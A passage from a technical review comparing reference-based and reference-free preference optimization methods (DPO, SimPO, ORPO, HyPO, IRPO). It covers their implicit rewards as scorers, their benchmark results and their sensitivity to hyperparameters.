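| 0.02 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 76.6 | 53.6 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| 0.005 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Every reward is zero before training, so the 50 percent in the first row is a convention for ties. The untrained policies do worse than chance, probably because summed log-probabilities favor short responses and UltraFeedback's chosen responses tend to be longer.

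As β falls, the reward's accuracy changes little and the policy's accuracy catches up with it. This is because the policy's log-odds for a pair equal the reward gap divided by β, plus the reference model's log-odds. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a total log-probability 50 lower than the rejected one's, which could easily happen if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer. The policy then ranks the pair correctly only if the reward gap exceeds 5 when β = 0.1, or 0.25 when β = 0.005. Chen and colleagues, whose earlier study Liu, Liu and Cohan discuss, had also noticed that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's rankings, and they blamed the KL constraint.

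A policy can rank responses accurately and still generate poor ones. At β = 0.005, where both policies ranked pairs most accurately, the Mistral model's AlpacaEval 2 score was lower than at 0.01 and the Tulu model's output was degenerate. That Tulu model still ranked 68 percent of pairs correctly by its own probabilities and 75 percent by its reward. Ranking only requires putting two existing texts in the right order, but generation also depends on how much probability the policy gives to all other texts.

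### Scoring DPO models without their reference

If the learned preference is in the log ratio, removing the reference model should make a DPO model a worse scorer. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* with RewardBench, their benchmark of prompts that each have one verified better response and one worse response. Its main sections are Chat, Chat Hard (subtle or trick questions), Safety (when to refuse) and Reasoning (math and code). Random guessing gets 50 percent.

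They scored 14 publicly released models with and without a reference. Every average fell, by between 4.5 and 18.0 points, and the mean drop was 11.6. These are six of the models:

| Model | With reference | Without | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 82.2 | 64.2 | −6.4 | −28.5 | −35.3 | −1.6 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 13B | 78.8 | 62.9 | −10.3 | −19.0 | −36.5 | +2.2 |
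| Nous Hermes 2 Mistral 7B | 78.0 | 62.5 | −6.1 | −21.2 | −48.7 | +13.7 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 75.4 | 64.5 | −9.2 | −16.6 | −18.3 | +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat | 71.3 | 66.8 | +35.8 | −29.9 | −27.9 | +3.9 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 69.7 | 60.0 | −6.1 | −13.7 | −25.3 | +6.1 |

The losses are concentrated in Safety and Chat Hard. In Reasoning, 11 of the 14 models scored higher without the reference, and the other three lost at most 1.6 points. Many of the code pairs differ by only a token or two, so most of the likelihood is common to both responses and cancels with or without a reference. In Safety, the pair is often a refusal and a harmful answer. The harmful answer may be the more natural continuation of the request, in which case it has the higher raw likelihood even after training has made refusals much more common. The Nous Hermes model's safety score fell to roughly a third, well below chance,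 so it systematically assigned higher likelihood to the wrong response.

Length is unlikely to have caused this. Lambert and colleagues designed RewardBench so that chosen responses are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter, which would help a scorer that sums log-probabilities. They mention several ways to normalize such a score but don't say which, if any, they used for these results.

The three Qwen models are unusual because their Chat scores rose by 25 to 36 points when the reference was removed. With the reference, they scored between 54 and 62 percent, not far from chance. Qwen's documentation does not make clear which reference model was used in training, so the low scores may have come from a mismatched reference. In a separate test, Lambert and colleagues deliberately used a similar but wrong base model as the reference, and accuracy fell to about chance. Scoring with a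 reference therefore depends on knowing which model training used. Two models can easily differ by tens of units of log-probability on a long response, and this difference can outweigh the smaller change made by preference training.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, ran a more controlled comparison. They took DPO models and ordinary reward models (classifiers that output a score directly) which had been trained on the same four preference datasets, with Tulu 2 13B as the DPO reference. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts. For most of them GPT-4o wrote both the right and the wrong response, so that a scorer could not simply prefer the style of a stronger model. Average accuracy in percent was:

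| Training data | DPO without reference | Classifier | DPO with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 54.4 | 60.1 | 62.1 |
| StackExchange | 53.6 | 56.9 | 59.9 |
| Nectar | 44.6 | 54.1 | 58.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 47.8 | 52.2 | 57.5 |

Removing the reference model lowered accuracy by 6.3 to 14.2 points. Part of this drop comes from length, because the researchers replaced π_ref with 1, which leaves the summed log-probability as the score, and that sum falls as a response gets longer. RM-Bench compares each right answer with each wrong one in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. In the chat section, a concise answer averages 40 tokens and a detailed wrong one 406. At −0.5 per token, their totals are −20 and −203, a gap that a difference in content could hardly ever overcome. Six of the nine comparisons for each prompt mix styles, and the right answer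 has the plainer style in three of those six. A scorer that always chose the shorter response in the mixed comparisons would get only those three right, so it could not average more than 67 percent even if it got every same-style comparison right. SimPO's average log-probability would not have this particular handicap.

Liu, Yao and colleagues suggest that DPO models outscored the classifiers because of the reference model. The drop in performance without it is weak support for this. DPO's loss trains the log ratio, not the raw likelihood, to rank pairs correctly, so removing the reference model would hurt performance whatever the source of DPO's lead. The classifiers are evidence against this explanation, because they have no reference model either and still beat the reference-free DPO score on all four datasets. A scorer can evidently work without a reference model if it was also trained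 without one.

### Models trained without a reference

The DPO models in the RewardBench and RM-Bench comparisons were all trained with a reference model in the loss. The results show where a DPO model's learned preferences are encoded, but they do not show how well a SimPO or ORPO model would score the same pairs.

The most direct evidence on SimPO comes from its own paper. Meng and colleagues scored held-out UltraFeedback pairs with each method's own reward, and SimPO's reward agreed with the preference labels more often than DPO's. So a reference-free reward can rank new pairs at least as well as one that uses a reference model, provided that training optimized the reference-free reward directly.

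The test is easy, however, because the held-out pairs come from the same dataset as the training pairs and share its prompts, labeling method and length bias. Even after SimPO training, longer responses tend to have a higher average log-probability, and UltraFeedback's chosen responses tend to be longer, so some of the agreement may come from length. RewardBench's Safety and Chat Hard sections, where raw likelihood did worst, would be a much harder test.

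Recent audits have not filled the gap. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 reward models for loss of confidence when prompts contain noise or responses change in style. The models include classifiers, generative judges and DPO models, but none appears to have been trained with SimPO or ORPO. The DPO models varied a great deal. On the chat questions, Tulu 2 13B showed no significant loss of confidence under any of the ten changes, while SOLAR 10.7B showed a significant loss under all five changes to response style, most of all when the responses gained length and Markdown structure. If models with the same form of reward can differ this much, results from DPO models are a poor guide to SimPO's reward.

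### Selecting math solutions without a reference

One experiment removed the reference from training as well as from scoring, and performance barely dropped. In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) wanted a process reward model, which scores a solution step by step, without paying to label each step. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on right and wrong solutions to about 33,000 math problems. The reward for a step is β times the sum of the log ratios of its tokens, and a solution's score is the reward of its worst step.

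To test the scorer, they had three models write up to 64 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark and kept the one with the highest score. Without selection, the three models solved 9.6, 44.6 and 63.2 percent of the problems. These are the results with 64 candidates:

| Reference in training | Reference in scoring | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
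| (no DPO) | no | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 |
| yes | yes | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |
| yes | no | 27.8 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| no | yes | 28.4 | 57.6 | 73.2 |
| no | no | 25.6 | 58.2 | 74.0 |

Averaged over 4, 16 and 64 candidates, accuracy was 50.4 percent with the reference in both places and 50.3 percent with it in neither. Removing the reference lowered accuracy on Mistral's solutions by 3.2 points and raised it slightly on the two Llama models' solutions. With 500 problems, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so neither change is strong evidence of a real effect. If the drop on Mistral's solutions is real, it may be because a Llama scorer assigns lower probability to another model family's phrasing for reasons unrelated to correctness.

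The first row suggests why the reference was not needed. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, used as a scorer with no further training, averaged 45.8 percent, compared with 39.1 percent without selection. Three published reward models that score whole responses averaged between 46.6 and 46.9 percent. The starting model's likelihood thus provided well over half of the total gain from selection.

Yuan, Li and colleagues explain the result in the same way. A strong reference model already gives good steps high probability and bad steps low probability, so subtracting its log-probability takes reward away from the good steps. For example, if a good step has a log-probability of −3 under the reference and −2 under the trained model, and a bad step has −10.5 and −9, the log ratios are 1 and 1.5. The bad step therefore scores higher, even though the trained model considers the good step far more likely. They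 add that the subtraction is useful in reinforcement learning, where it keeps training from putting effort into steps the model already gets right. It is a drawback only when the aim is to choose among finished answers.

This is more consistent with the RewardBench results than it first appears, because removing the reference did little harm there in math and code either. A model that can solve a problem tends to assign higher likelihood to correct working than to mistakes, so its likelihood is already a measure of quality. The same reasoning doesn't apply to deciding when to refuse a request. The starting model also matters. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had already been through preference training at Meta, and a weaker model's likelihood would be less useful for scoring responses.

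The experiment also doesn't test SimPO, because the reference-free version it uses sums log-probabilities over each step and has no target margin. That makes it closer to CPO's preference term. The paper justifies dropping the reference by treating log π_ref as a constant that cancels, but if the reference is uniform over tokens, that term grows in magnitude with the number of tokens in a step. The reference-free score therefore penalizes long steps. This did no visible harm in the experiment, but it might on problems where the correct solution needs a long step.

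As with the degenerate Tulu model, the ability to score responses did not match the ability to generate them. When the DPO-trained scorer solved the problems itself, its accuracy was 25.8 percent, down from 45.2 percent before training. KTO was the only one of the four losses tested that improved the model's own answers, but it produced the worst scorer.

Saving the reference model's computation matters most when small models write the candidates. In the paper's timings, scoring with the reference model made the whole procedure about 50 percent slower for Mistral's solutions and 10 percent slower for the 70B model's.

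### Comparing scores across prompts and models

Choosing among answers to one prompt requires only their ranking, which SimPO's reward preserves. Accuracy on pairs is a good guide to how well a reward does this. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on a harder successor to RewardBench, then used each model to pick the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks. The RewardBench 2 scores and the best-of-16 results had a correlation of 0.87.

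The size of a score gap is harder to interpret, even without the distortion from γ. Malik and colleagues include a test with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good scorer should put every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the differences among the right answers. Suppose a model gives the one-token answers "Red", "Indigo" and "Pink" probabilities of 0.4, 0.01 and 0.004. With β = 2, SimPO's reward ranks them correctly, but "Red" leads "Indigo" by 7.4 and "Indigo" leads "Pink" by only 1.8. The larger gap reflects how often people mention each color. DPO's reward would give "Red" and "Indigo" equal scores if training had changed their probabilities by the same factor.

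Without a reference model, the implicit reward also has no meaningful zero. At DPO's optimum, the implicit reward is the true reward minus β log Z(x), which is an average of the reward over the reference model's own responses, with extra weight on the best ones. A score of zero therefore means roughly "as good as what the reference model would write here". A decent answer scores lower on a prompt that the reference model handles well, but zero means the same thing for every prompt. With SimPO, a good answer to "What is 2 + 2?" might have an average log-probability of −0.1 and a good poem −1.8, which gives rewards of −0.2 and −3.6 with β = 2. Filtering a dataset with a cutoff of −1 would remove the good poem and keep any fluent answer to the sum.

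Comparisons between models have the same problem, because a model that is more confident in general gives every response a higher SimPO reward. The tokenizer also affects the reward by changing the number of tokens in a response. A total log-probability of −60 averages −0.6 over 100 tokens and −0.75 over 80. DPO rewards from two models are comparable if and only if both used the same reference and the same β.

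The lack of a reference model matters most when the score becomes a training target. SimPO's reward is highest, at zero, when the model is certain of every token. A phrase repeated many times can come close to this, because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict. If both the trained and the starting model give such text an average log-probability of −0.05, its SimPO reward at β = 2 is −0.1, far above the −2.2 of the specific answer about bread, while its DPO reward is zero. Preference pairs seldom contain text like this, so accuracy on pairs would not reveal the weakness. Malik and colleagues found a related limit when they trained policies by PPO with 17 ordinary reward models. Benchmark accuracy helped to identify the worst reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similar results, and high-scoring ones built on a different base model from the policy's often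 did worse.

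## Benchmark comparisons with and without a reference model

The papers that introduced ORPO and SimPO both reported that their methods scored higher than DPO on chat benchmarks. How much of that lead remains in later comparisons depends largely on how carefully DPO was tuned.

### The original results

Hong and colleagues compared ORPO mainly with Zephyr-β, an existing public chat model trained from Mistral 7B with SFT and then DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, Zephyr-β had a raw win rate of 10.99 percent. Mistral 7B trained with ORPO reached 11.33 percent, or 12.20 percent when trained on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. Each score has a standard error of about 1 percentage point, so neither lead is statistically meaningful.

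They also compared the two methods on small OPT models, with a reward model picking the better answer. On HH-RLHF prompts, ORPO beat DPO 42 percent of the time at 125 million parameters, 49 percent at 350 million and 71 percent at 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback the figures were 49, 51 and 58 percent. ORPO's advantage grew with size, but the trend did not carry over to the larger models in the SimPO paper, where ORPO trailed DPO in all four settings. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates that Meng and colleagues reported:

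| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 17.1 | 6.2 | 26.0 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| R-DPO | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |

SimPO led DPO by 3.8 to 6.4 points here, and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard.

The ORPO entry for Mistral-Base has a length-controlled win rate of 14.7, a raw win rate of 12.2 and an MT-Bench score of 7.3, which match the published scores of the ORPO model that Hong and colleagues released. The match may be a coincidence, since Meng and colleagues write that they started ORPO from the same SFT models as the other methods. If they reused the released model's scores, the comparison with the other methods reflects differences in training data as well as in the loss.

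The SimPO paper's strongest model was trained from Gemma 2 9B and had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4%. SimPO training raised Gemma from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on user votes, where the trained model ranked first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. This is rare evidence from people rather than a judge model, but it compares SimPO with the starting model, not with DPO.

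### The savings in time and memory

On eight H100 GPUs, SimPO took about 20 percent less time and used about 10 percent less memory per GPU than an ordinary DPO implementation, though a different implementation of DPO can use as little memory as SimPO.

Hong and colleagues point out that dropping the reference model halves the number of forward passes, in which a model computes the probabilities of a text. The saving in time is smaller because training also needs a backward pass, which computes the gradients and takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation, the policy's two passes take 3 units and the reference model's single pass takes 1. Removing the reference model therefore saves at most a quarter of the time, close to the 20 percent that Meng and colleagues measured.

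Even this saving shrinks during a hyperparameter search, because every run can reuse the stored outputs of a single reference-model pass over the pairs. SimPO also adds a hyperparameter, γ, to tune.

### Tuning DPO and removing only the reference

Zephyr-β used DPO with β = 0.1 and scored 13.42, while the released ORPO model scored 14.7. In Liu and colleagues' sweep, the same starting model as Zephyr-β did best at β = 0.01, scoring 16.25. Tuning β turned ORPO's lead of about 1.3 points into a deficit of about 1.5. This shows that ORPO's lead depended on a weak DPO baseline. It does not establish that DPO is better, because nobody tuned ORPO in the same way for this comparison and its training data differed.

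The sweep also suggests why DPO breaks down when β is too small. Training greatly changed the probabilities of a few tokens, lowering some by an average factor of about 22,000. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-sequence token's probability fell the most, and it fell further at smaller β, so outputs grew longer as the constraint weakened. A penalty on the probability of a whole response does little to prevent such extreme changes to single tokens.

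Liu and colleagues then removed the reference model and put nothing in its place: no length normalization, no margin and no SFT term. They also tried a different reference, the SFT model's probability of the response without the prompt. The reward in that case measures how much the prompt raises the probability of the response. The table shows the best run of each on Mistral 7B, with ranking accuracy according to the policy's own probabilities:

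| Training | Best β | Win rate | Ranking accuracy | Output length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | | 7.57 | 43.5% | 205 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 16.25 | 60.5% | 359 |
| No reference | 100 | 12.84 | 69.7% | 745 |
| Reference without the prompt | 0.01 | 13.63 | 60.2% | 389 |

Removing the reference model lowered the score by 3.4 points and doubled the length of the output. The model trained without a reference gave more extreme probabilities to the end-of-sequence token, but it distinguished less between the end of a good response and the end of a bad one. It also ranked the pairs most accurately, which is another case where more accurate ranking did not lead to better writing.

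This is the cleanest test of the reference model's effect in a loss that sums log-probabilities. It is weaker evidence about SimPO, because length normalization corrects much of the damage seen here.

A better reference helped more than any change of loss in these experiments. With Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, the same starting model reached 20.25 at β = 1. But that reference model scored 20.55, so training may have transferred some of its ability. A stronger reference was not always better. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 34.40, but using it as the reference brought the Mistral model to only 15.37.

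### Sensitivity to hyperparameters

A method's best run matters less to someone who can do only a few runs. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore studied whole distributions of runs with Phi-3 Medium, using about 86,000 GPU hours.

The best runs of DPO, LN-DPO (its length-normalized version) and SimPO were very close, with average reward-model scores within 0.05 of each other. In a direct comparison of answers, SimPO's best run beat DPO's 51.1 percent of the time and lost 47.5 percent. When each method's 75th-percentile run was used instead, DPO won only 44.3 percent of comparisons. Many DPO runs did not improve on the SFT model, and lower values of β gave better but more erratic results.

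Ahrabian and colleagues recommend starting with SimPO, at a β of 1 or 1.5 and a γ of about 1.2. They prefer LN-DPO when a drop in other skills would be a serious problem, because nothing in SimPO limits how far the trained model diverges from the starting model.

SimPO's apparent robustness depends partly on the search ranges. DPO's β varied by a factor of 50, while SimPO's varied by a factor of 2.5. A wider range includes more bad values, which lowers the distribution of results. Ahrabian and colleagues extended each range until results levelled off or became very erratic, but this rule doesn't make the ranges comparable. The advice is still useful to someone who would have searched the same ranges.

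Gorbatovski and colleagues found nearly the opposite when they plotted quality against the ratio of learning rate to β. Losses based on the log ratio to a reference model were generally more stable and less likely to deteriorate, but their best runs were no better.

Good settings also don't transfer well between tasks. In the same study, SimPO's best β was 1 for Llama 3.1 8B on chat data and 20 for Qwen2.5 14B on math. For ORPO's odds-ratio loss, the best β was 0.5 on the chat data and 0.005 on math.

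### ORPO with a separate SFT stage

To compare ORPO fairly with DPO, Gorbatovski and colleagues split it into two stages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B first on UltraFeedback's chosen responses, then on the preference pairs with the odds-ratio term alone. Both stages used the same dataset, so the split version used no extra examples.

| Starting point | Loss on the pairs | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
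|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | SFT and odds ratio | 14.8 | 10.3 | 8.4 |
| SFT model | SFT and odds ratio | 13.4 | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| SFT model | Odds ratio only | 24.1 | 17.8 | 15.3 |
| SFT model | DPO | 23.4 | 20.0 | 17.5 |

The first row is ORPO as Hong and colleagues designed it. Running SFT first did not help as long as the SFT term stayed in the loss (second row). The score rose only when that term was removed from the second stage. Continuing to imitate the chosen responses apparently interfered with learning from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses.

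The SimPO paper tested ORPO with its SFT term, which is the weaker form of the method. The stronger form drops that term and so loses ORPO's main convenience, a single training stage, but it still needs no reference model. It performs about as well as DPO, scoring slightly higher on the length-controlled win rate and about 2 points lower on the other two measures.

### Eight losses under one protocol

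The main comparison used UltraChat, a dataset of chat conversations, for SFT and UltraFeedback for preference training. Gorbatovski and colleagues had added a parameter β to ORPO's odds-ratio term. Tuning β instead of leaving it at the usual value of 1 raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on the 8B model by 3.5 points. They tried at least six values of β for each loss and usually several learning rates.

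Gorbatovski and colleagues divide the losses into four pairwise ones, which compare the two responses, and four pointwise ones, which have separate terms for each response. The table gives each method's best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for the Llama models, and its average accuracy on six math benchmarks for Qwen2.5 14B.

| Loss | Type | Reference | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B, math |
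|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | yes | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | yes | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | no | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO, odds ratio only | pairwise | no | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | yes | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | yes | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | yes | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | no | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

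Having a reference model made no consistent difference among the pairwise losses. On the 8B model, the two losses with a reference, DPO and IPO, averaged 27.5, and the two without, SimPO and ORPO, averaged 28.0. The reference-free losses did better on Arena-Hard, where SimPO scored 21.5 and ORPO scored 20.9, compared with about 19 for DPO and IPO. In math, SimPO was the weakest of the four, and ORPO tied with DPO.

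The order within the pairwise group is not reliable. ORPO drops from first place to last on the 8B model when the three best runs are averaged, scoring 25.7 compared with 26.2 for DPO, 27.0 for SimPO and 27.1 for IPO. SimPO may also have had more to gain from tuning, because Gorbatovski and colleagues tried only one learning rate for it on this model.

Whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise mattered more than whether it used a reference model. On the 8B model, the pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points above the pointwise ones, and every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss. The same happened with Mistral 7B. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two labeled groups of four, so random labels would have a 1 in 70 chance of putting all the pairwise losses on top. On the 3B model, however, the length-controlled difference was only half a point.

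A stricter test is to keep the score fixed and change only the type of loss. ORPO and ASFT both use the log odds as the score but have different types of loss, and they reached 28.3 and 20.8 on the 8B model. With AlphaPO's reward, the 14B model solved 31.6 percent of math problems when trained with the pairwise loss and 29.2 percent with the pointwise loss. The two losses gave nearly equal results at 7B.

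These results weaken the case for the particular scores that SimPO and ORPO use, and also for the reference model, since three of the four losses in the worse group use one.

### When there is little SFT data

The reference model seemed to help when the starting model had seen little SFT data. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained seven starting models on between 1 and 100 percent of UltraChat, or about 2,000 to 208,000 examples. With 10 percent of the data, the methods generally reached at least 95 percent of their full-data scores. With 1 to 5 percent, DPO and IPO did best. At 3 percent, even ASFT beat SimPO and ORPO.

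This counts somewhat against the argument for dropping a weak reference, because a model with little SFT is a weak reference. One possible explanation for the result is that SimPO and ORPO, unlike DPO, must first correct the rankings implied by the starting model's likelihoods, and those rankings are probably worse after so little SFT.

Another possible explanation is that all the runs reused hyperparameters chosen for a starting model trained on the full SFT dataset. If the reference-free losses are more sensitive to hyperparameters, retuning might close the gap.

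### The prompt-bias explanation

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the advantage of pairwise losses to prompt-specific bias, the average score a model gives to all responses to a prompt. This average can vary between prompts for reasons unrelated to which response is better.

Raising or lowering both scores by the same amount leaves a pairwise loss unchanged but usually changes a pointwise one. Suppose the log odds of the chosen and rejected responses are 3 and 1. The pair is already in the right order, but lowering both by 2 still cuts ASFT's alignment loss from 1.36 to 0.63. ORPO's odds-ratio loss stays at 0.13.

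On this account, shifting the scores takes capacity that the model could have used on harder pairs. The model has enough capacity for both on an easy task and too little to do either well on a very hard one, so the difference should appear at intermediate difficulty. This matches both the summarization results, where seven of the eight loss functions had win rates above 90 percent, and the small differences on the 3B chat model.

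A toy experiment supports the idea. Each prompt was a random number with two responses of random quality, and a tiny network learned to score them. In one version, Gorbatovski and colleagues added 0.9 to both responses' scores for half of the prompts, which left the correct ranking unchanged. All the losses were equally accurate without this bias. With it, the pairwise losses were more accurate when the network had about three hidden units, but not when it had only one hidden unit or more than four.

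The evidence from real models is more limited. On the 8B model, differences between prompts accounted for more of the variation in scores after pairwise training than after pointwise training, as the theory predicts, but the results on the 3B model were mixed. The 8B result shows that pointwise losses reduce prompt bias, but not that this reduction lowers their accuracy on other pairs. The theory also lacks an independent measure of difficulty, so it is easy to call a task intermediate in difficulty after seeing that the losses differ on it.

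ASFT had the lowest score on the 8B model, which fits the account well. Unlike log ratios to a reference model, log odds start out high for predictable answers and low for unpredictable ones, so ASFT has more bias to remove than the other pointwise losses.

### Keeping part of the reference

Some newer methods try to keep the benefit of a reference model without its drawbacks. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, focus on pairs for which the reference model prefers the rejected response. Let Δ be the policy's log-probability for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and let Δ_ref be the same difference for the reference model. DPO uses Δ − Δ_ref. Their method, HyPO, uses

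Δ − max(0, Δ_ref)

If the reference model ranks the pair correctly, HyPO is the same as DPO. If it ranks the pair wrongly, HyPO drops the reference term. Suppose β = 1, Δ_ref = −3 and Δ = −1. The policy still prefers the wrong response, but DPO gives the pair a weight of only 0.12 because the policy has improved so much on the reference. HyPO gives it a weight of 0.73.

HyPO won 55.9 percent of direct comparisons with DPO on AlpacaEval 2, with all other settings the same. The share of held-out pairs that the policy itself ranked correctly rose from 55.9 to 60.4 percent.

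The headline scores are higher, but they also reflect a constant margin and a reference model already trained with SimPO. The paper's ablation on Llama 3 separates these effects. The average of the length-controlled and raw win rates across the Base and Instruct settings is 32.1 for DPO, 36.5 for SimPO, 36.8 for HyPO without these two additions and 41.0 for the full method. Ignoring the reference on wrongly ranked pairs raises DPO to about SimPO's level. Nearly all of the lead over SimPO comes from the better reference, which requires a complete SimPO run first.

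HyPO may also favor long answers. It sums log-probabilities, so the reference model will tend to rank a pair wrongly when the chosen response is longer, and HyPO gives those pairs extra weight. On Mistral-Instruct, its lead over SimPO was 7.9 points in raw win rate but only 0.5 after correction for length. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge the risk that HyPO will give extra weight to a mislabeled pair when the reference model ranks it correctly.

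Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, replace the starting model with a reference that nobody has to choose. They imagine a policy π_w that wrote the chosen responses and a policy π_l that wrote the rejected ones. The objective has a KL penalty toward π_w and a further penalty on text that π_l finds probable. The usual derivation then gives the reward

β log π(y|x) − β log(π_w(y|x)/π_l(y|x))

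plus a term that cancels within a pair. Neither imagined policy is available, so a classifier learns to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, and its odds estimate the ratio. If it gives the chosen response an 80 percent chance of being a chosen one and the rejected response a 30 percent chance, the odds are 4 and 0.43. The margin for the pair is then β(log 4 − log 0.43), or about 2.2β. In effect, IRPO is the unnormalized form of SimPO with a learned margin for each pair instead of a fixed γ.

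This reference protects against nonsense less than the derivation suggests. A KL penalty toward π_w alone would keep nonsense rare, because π_w produces fluent text, but dividing by π_l removes what the two policies share, including their fluency. The method also still needs an extra model, a classifier with 1 billion parameters in the Llama experiments and 7 billion in the Mistral ones.

In all four settings that Jang and colleagues tested, IRPO had a lower length-controlled win rate than SimPO, though a length-normalized version of IRPO beat SimPO in one setting. The largest gain they report, 15.4 points, matches IRPO's lead over DPO in raw win rate on Mistral-Instruct, but that lead shrinks to 2.7 points after correcting for length. IRPO's main advantage is that it has no γ to tune.

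### Why SimPO's lead persists in some comparisons

Both of these papers also report DPO and SimPO scores in the SimPO paper's settings, and SimPO leads in each. These are length-controlled win rates:

| Reported by | Mistral-Base, DPO | Mistral-Base, SimPO | Llama-3-Instruct, DPO | Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 15.1 | 21.5 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 22.6 | 27.3 | 40.9 | 46.0 |
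| Jang and colleagues | 15.1 | 21.8 | 39.0 | 43.5 |

On Mistral-Base, Yuan and colleagues' DPO model scored higher than Meng and colleagues' SimPO model. How a research group trains and evaluates its models can therefore affect scores more than the choice between the two methods, so a single ranking should not combine scores from separate papers.

The narrow range of β tried for DPO may explain part of SimPO's lead. Yuan and colleagues tried only 0.01 and 0.1. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched more widely and found that 0.003 worked best for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 for Mistral 7B. This evidence is indirect because the best β depends on the rest of the training setup. For example, Liu and colleagues trained for up to three epochs, and their Mistral model got worse below 0.01. The wider search also covered only models that started from a pretrained base, so it does not explain SimPO's lead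 in the Instruct settings.

### The limits of judge-scored chat benchmarks

Most of these scores measure how often a GPT-4 model prefers an answer. In the Base settings, GPT-4 also scored the responses in the training pairs, so a method can do well by learning what GPT-4 rates highly. Liu and colleagues note that judge models are inconsistent and favor their own outputs. They also note that their study had no human evaluation.

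Style accounts for some of the differences. In the style-corrected Arena-Hard scores that Jang and colleagues report, SimPO led DPO by 7.4 points on Mistral-Base but by only 0.3 to 1.7 points in the three Instruct settings. The Instruct gaps are too small to tell whether people would notice any difference between the models.

The usual way of picking the best run adds another bias. For example, Gorbatovski and colleagues chose the best settings by their AlpacaEval 2 scores, then reported the scores on those same prompts. The highest of many noisy scores is likely to be too high, and this tends to inflate a method's score more when it has more runs. Choosing settings on one set of prompts and reporting results on another would remove this bias.

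A chat win rate also does not measure most of the abilities a model can lose, such as the math skill that Llama 3 lost at SimPO's higher learning rate. It does not show whether a model refuses harmful requests or whether its implicit reward scores responses well.

Finally, the models in these comparisons have at most 14 billion parameters, and the results change with size even within that range. Pairwise losses led in chat at 7 to 8 billion parameters, but in math only at 14 billion. The ranking of SimPO and DPO is also unstable. When Yuan and colleagues trained a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, SimPO led by 1.7 points on the length-controlled win rate, but DPO led by 2.8 points on the raw win rate and by 1.6 on Arena-Hard.
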